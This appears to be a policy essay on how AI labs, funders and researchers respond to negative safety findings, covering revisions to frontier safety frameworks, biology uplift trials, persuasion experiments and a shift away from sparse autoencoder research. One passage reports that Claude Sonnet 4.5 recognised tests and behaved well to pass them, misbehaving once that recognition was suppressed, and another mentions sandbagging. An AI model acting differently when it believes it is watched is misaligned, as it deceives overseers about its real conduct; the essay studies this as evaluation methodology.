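The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had been a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The argument may be right, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, and outsiders have less reason to rely on a commitment that lasts only until competitors catch up.

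Some revisions tighten the rules. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of capability levels, for risks that are significant but not severe, and recommended stronger security for models that could help with weapons, hacking or manipulation.

A company can also apply its own threshold even when the answer is unwelcome. Anthropic's policy treats AI research as a critical risk if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. In July 2026 it made the threshold harder to reach by clarifying that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions in the company's August report had also become more detailed. Yet on November 10 Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from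 Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

These two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about the company's direction, but the difference matters under Anthropic's rules. Anthropic must seek outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. The policy does not clearly require that review if the company has crossed the threshold but no single model has. A plan that linked each possible finding to an action would have exposed this gap before anyone needed the answer.

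Anthropic and Google publish the history of their policies, so outsiders can follow all these changes. Anthropic's board must also approve each revision. Companies could reduce the remaining suspicion by judging every model under the rules in force when its tests began, and by publishing the result under both versions if the rules change in the meantime. Anthropic's new exclusion of insiders would then have applied only to models it started testing after May 14, 2025. Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the older standard, or Anthropic would have had to say publicly that it did not.

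## What should labs, funders and researchers do next?

Most negative findings are reported before anyone has agreed how to respond to them. Labs, funders and researchers can still sort their options by how long each would take to undo if the finding proved wrong or became outdated.

Suppose a lab tests its models every six months, so on average it notices a dangerous new ability three months after it appears. If the lab has relaxed a filter that it can restore the same day, people have three months to misuse the model. If it has dismantled a safeguard that takes nine months to rebuild, they have 12 months. Testing every month would shorten the first period to about two weeks, but the second only to about nine and a half months.

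| | Within a month | Within a year | Not on one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | Publish the upper bound and the test's gaps; relax precautions they can restore in a day; set a retest date | Make filters more precise; repeat the test with newer models and different users | Dismantle safeguards that take long to build; publish a model's weights; stop measuring the risk |
| Funders | Rewrite calls for new proposals | Let some grants end on schedule; pay for a replication and for tests of other threat models | Close a trained team or leave the field |
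| Researchers | Publish the result with its limits; start on the raw records | Find the cause of the null; study the next untested step in the argument | Declare the threat closed |

### What a lab can change

A lab can improve the wording of its own result now. "No significant uplift" accurately describes the Active Site trial, but readers learn much more if told that models from mid-2025 did not measurably help novices finish the tasks, that the trial could not exclude a 2.6-fold increase in the success rate, and that it did not test trained people.

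A lab can relax precautions within the same month if they are easy to restore. For example, if its filter mistakenly blocks ordinary biology questions, a negative finding is a good reason to let more of them through. A trial of novices supports this only for the elementary questions a novice would ask, because it does not test what a trained person could do with advanced answers. Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, cannot be reversed.

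Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, drew five lessons from it in a February 2026 post for METR. One is that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Righetti distinguishes the date when a company must start building a safeguard from the date when it must work reliably. The filters that block weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that introduces a filter early can also use customers' complaints to make it block fewer harmless questions. After a negative finding, it is better to spend the following year improving the filter this way than to switch it off.

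OpenAI's 2025 framework is a good example of how to qualify a reassuring result. In April, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be. It also promised to start work on safeguards for any model that seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. Three months later it applied its "High" biological rating to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, which would have surprised readers who remembered only the reassurance.

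The best time to write the rules for crossing a threshold is just after a test has shown that no model is near it. OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a model would need at "Critical", its highest level, and expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. Constantin reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, two weeks before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking.

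A lab should also be slow to apply a negative finding to modified versions of the same model. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, fine-tuned versions of a model below the High threshold (versions trained further for a particular purpose) ordinarily need no new safety measures unless there is reason to think their abilities have risen significantly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Fortune. Research on political persuasion has since shown that a model can change substantially after its main training.

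### Persuasion, the risk OpenAI stopped tracking

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in the same April 2025 revision, but not because of a negative finding. Its recent models had already risen to "medium" risk for persuasion, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted.

OpenAI's reason was that persuasion fell outside its criteria for tracking risks, and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating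 influence operations.

Three months later, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The most persuasive, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, while the August 2024 version moved them by less than 9. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points. A lab that retests persuasion only when it trains a larger model would therefore miss changes as big as the one between the two versions of GPT-4o.

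Hackenburg and colleagues also built a program that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the model send that one. This raised the effect of a small model with public weights from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion.

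A 2025 experiment with Claude 3.5 found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 19,145 people and got a different result. On a question about college tuition for immigrants, talking to a model raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but that comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, and the researchers had to adjust a figure from the earlier study.

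The videos lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the model, so some of the models' advantage may come from the extra time. A campaign can also show a video to people who would never agree to argue with a chatbot. Even so, the earlier null result is out of date as a guide to what one conversation can do.

The study also shows how easily a tester can underestimate a model. Hackenburg and colleagues had found that models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, 27% more so than with a basic instruction. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same instruction, its persuasive effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7. A tester who used only the best-known prompt would have underestimated GPT-4.1 by about a quarter.

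None of these experiments shows that persuasion can cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the scale of harm OpenAI requires. A change of 10 or 20 points just after a conversation, among paid participants, falls far short of that. But the experiments are relevant to two of OpenAI's other criteria, because persuasion is clearly measurable and a machine that persuades people in conversation better than a campaign advertisement does is at least partly new. The small model's success supports OpenAI's view that society needs other defences, since a company can't stop people misusing somebody else's model by restricting its own.

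Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it announced a critical level for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Its threshold also requires severe harm, but Google considers manipulation a plausible way to cause it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes nine experiments, supervised by Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how far it changes what people believe or do. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, still studies the subject too, and lists human influence among six areas of risk in *Our Research Agenda*.

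In May 2026, 13 months after dropping persuasion, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework has a risk tier for "harmful manipulation", so these requirements have brought the subject back into a formal policy.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for no longer letting persuasion decide whether it releases a model, but a weaker one for dropping persuasion from the results it publishes with each major release. It said it would keep studying persuasion, but outsiders lost a regular measurement while models' persuasive ability was growing. A lab that downgrades a risk can keep publishing the score, particularly when the test is a survey experiment, which is much quicker than a laboratory trial.

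### Are more trials worth paying for?

A funder's most direct response to the Active Site result is to pay for another trial. The original trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. Righetti estimates that one leading set of virology questions cost about $0.4 million and the Lab-Bench biology tests cost $2.9 million. Such benchmarks often become too easy for new models within months, so trials and benchmarks may cost a similar amount per year of useful life.

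Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run a trial like this for every release. Righetti proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps every six months, to check whether the quick tests that companies run on each model are still reliable. Companies could jointly fund these trials, or government institutes could run them.

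Righetti helped run the trial, and the post advertises jobs at Active Site, so readers should expect some enthusiasm for more trials. But the post also includes much of the case against them. Each trial directly tests only one threat model. Other companies may need months to build useful tools around a model, so a trial can underestimate what people will eventually do with it. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial later finds a serious risk. A developer that publishes its weights can't tighten them after release, so it would need the trial's result beforehand.

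Slow publication is another problem. Active Site's results appeared about six months after its novices finished. If trials took place every six months with the same delay, the newest published result would always be between six and 12 months old. With the illustrative half-life of one year, 71% of such findings would still hold at six months and 50% at 12. Publishing within two months would reduce the maximum age to eight months. Running a trial every two months without publishing faster would achieve the same but take three times as many trials.

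A trial is also poor value if nobody would act on the result. Anthropic has no rule for relaxing its biological safeguards, so another null result about novices might not change them. The same result could matter a good deal to a developer deciding whether to publish weights, or to a funder dividing a budget. Before paying for a trial, a funder should be able to name at least one decision that depends on the result.

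Size matters too, because a trial of 153 people was too small to exclude a doubling of the success rate. If 60% of the $1.9 million was fixed and the rest was about $5,000 per participant, a repeat with the 1,020 people needed to exclude a doubling would cost about $6.2 million. A trial of a single task that 20% of people complete unaided would need only about 260 people and cost about $2.4 million. The split between fixed and per-participant costs is a guess, though Righetti does say that most costs are fixed. Assembling DNA would be a good task to choose, since 18% of the internet group managed it and newer models give better advice on it. The result would be less informative about the whole process, but it would settle more than another inconclusive trial of the whole process.

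On these figures, regular trials are worth funding if they are large enough to rule out an effect that matters and their organisers publish the results quickly. A funder who can't afford that should pay for one adequate trial a year instead of two small ones.

### Where new grants should go

Funders should redirect new grants before they cut existing teams, since this avoids losing anyone's skills. Within a month of a negative finding, a funder can rewrite its next call for proposals, asking applicants who want to study the same threat to explain what the finding left open and inviting others to test different threat models.

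After Active Site, the obvious next step is to run trials of trained people. Righetti warns that these will be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when a team is designing something new than when it is following an established method. The research also needs closer oversight because its results could help an attacker. Righetti therefore wants researchers to start small pilot studies now. A funder who waits for a second null result about novices before paying for a study of experts will lose a year or more.

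Funders can also pay for research on when to retest. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked which improvements to a released model should trigger a new evaluation, and whether cheap tests can show when an expensive one is needed. The Active Site trial provides one comparison between benchmark scores and laboratory performance. Two trials a year would add only six more comparisons in three years, too few to establish how well benchmarks predict uplift. Adding models to each trial would help, and Righetti says this is straightforward once the participants are in place. But if 77 people share three models, only about 26 use each one, so the estimate for each model is much less precise.

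Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since funded one such retest, in which Chen and colleagues found that newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. It would have had no reason to fund the study if it had treated the earlier null result as final.

### Finding out why the test came out negative

In February 2026 Righetti asked how anyone could go through hundreds of pages of records to find where the models had given wrong advice. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND did this for one task, but their analysis appeared only in November, more than a year after the trial. Organisers could budget money and staff for such an analysis from the start. They would then know much sooner whether a null result came from bad advice, poor manual skill or too little time.

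Tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 show why the cause of a negative finding matters. The model's rate of misconduct on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. As Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts, the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with recognising a test, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

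The 8% may partly reflect side effects of changing the model's internal activity. These tests also measured tendencies rather than abilities, but the same check is useful in a dangerous-capability evaluation if researchers suspect that a model is sandbagging. If a lab had published the zero without looking for its cause, it would have reported a training success when much of the change was in how the model responded to tests.

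Once researchers know the cause of a negative finding, they can choose which step to study next. In Active Site's DNA assembly task, 29 of the 60 people in the reanalysis had a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 2.1 times as many successes. If all 29 people with a workable plan had also managed the practical work, there would have been 2.4 times as many. Planning and practical work therefore held people back about equally.

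Newer models have already corrected several of the planning errors, so the larger unknown is whether they can also help with hands-on lab work. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although Righetti thinks pictures could help a model find out what went wrong. A useful next study could teach all participants to send photographs and compare how often they recover from a failed attempt with a 2025 model and with a current one. This study would be much smaller than a trial of the whole process, and a second null result would be more informative because participants would have used the models properly.

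### A research team that changed direction

Researchers also have to decide when repeated negative results justify abandoning a method. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that researchers train to break another model's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that each will match a concept a person would recognise. The team was judging a research method rather than a dangerous capability, but it had to weigh the same kind of evidence.

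Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these features could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by tricks the detector had not seen. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The linear probe was almost perfect, and detectors using about 20 features did distinctly worse on the new tricks. The researchers had expected the features to do better on these, because the features should capture the essential concepts and ignore accidental details.

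The team suspected that the autoencoders had seen too little chat during training. It trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. The researchers called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They wrote that no single negative result was a strong update, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited the method best. They changed direction because other groups had also found poor results on other tasks, such as removing knowledge from a model or steering its behaviour. They reasoned that if the method were a major advance, somebody should have found it easier to show clear successes.

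These results were not all independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also tested the features as detectors, and two of its five authors belonged to the DeepMind team. The work on steering and removing knowledge is stronger support because it could have succeeded even if the features made poor detectors.

The team moved to other projects, such as comparing the internals of different models and studying models trained to deceive. It could reasonably make this decision on weaker evidence than a lab would need before removing a safeguard. A team that wrongly gives up a research method loses time, but others can continue the work, whereas a lab that wrongly removes a safeguard puts the public at risk.

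The decision looks fairly sound in hindsight. In December 2025, Google DeepMind still thought the method useful for discovering unexpected things inside models, but not useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. The team mainly regretted spending much of 2024 improving technical scores, such as how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a model's activity, without knowing what score would make the tool useful. It thought it would have progressed much faster by testing the method on practical tasks from the start.

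In the same month, Google DeepMind partly returned to sparse autoencoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) announced a large new set of tools for studying the company's Gemma 3 models, including new sparse autoencoders trained in response to a surge of work that used them to study complex behaviour. This fits the original decision, which had kept the method as one tool among several. Two months later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in a test on artificial data whose true features were known in advance, the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

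In March 2025 the team had also said it might return to the method if it saw an important and tractable research direction, or significant progress on the method's main flaws. Few teams say even this much, but these conditions are too vague for an outsider to tell whether the surge of new work met them. The team had pointed out that a failed test can still measure later progress, so it could have set a stricter condition by promising to reconsider once a detector built from these features matched the linear probe on unfamiliar tricks. Anyone could then have run the test and told the team if the detector met that condition.
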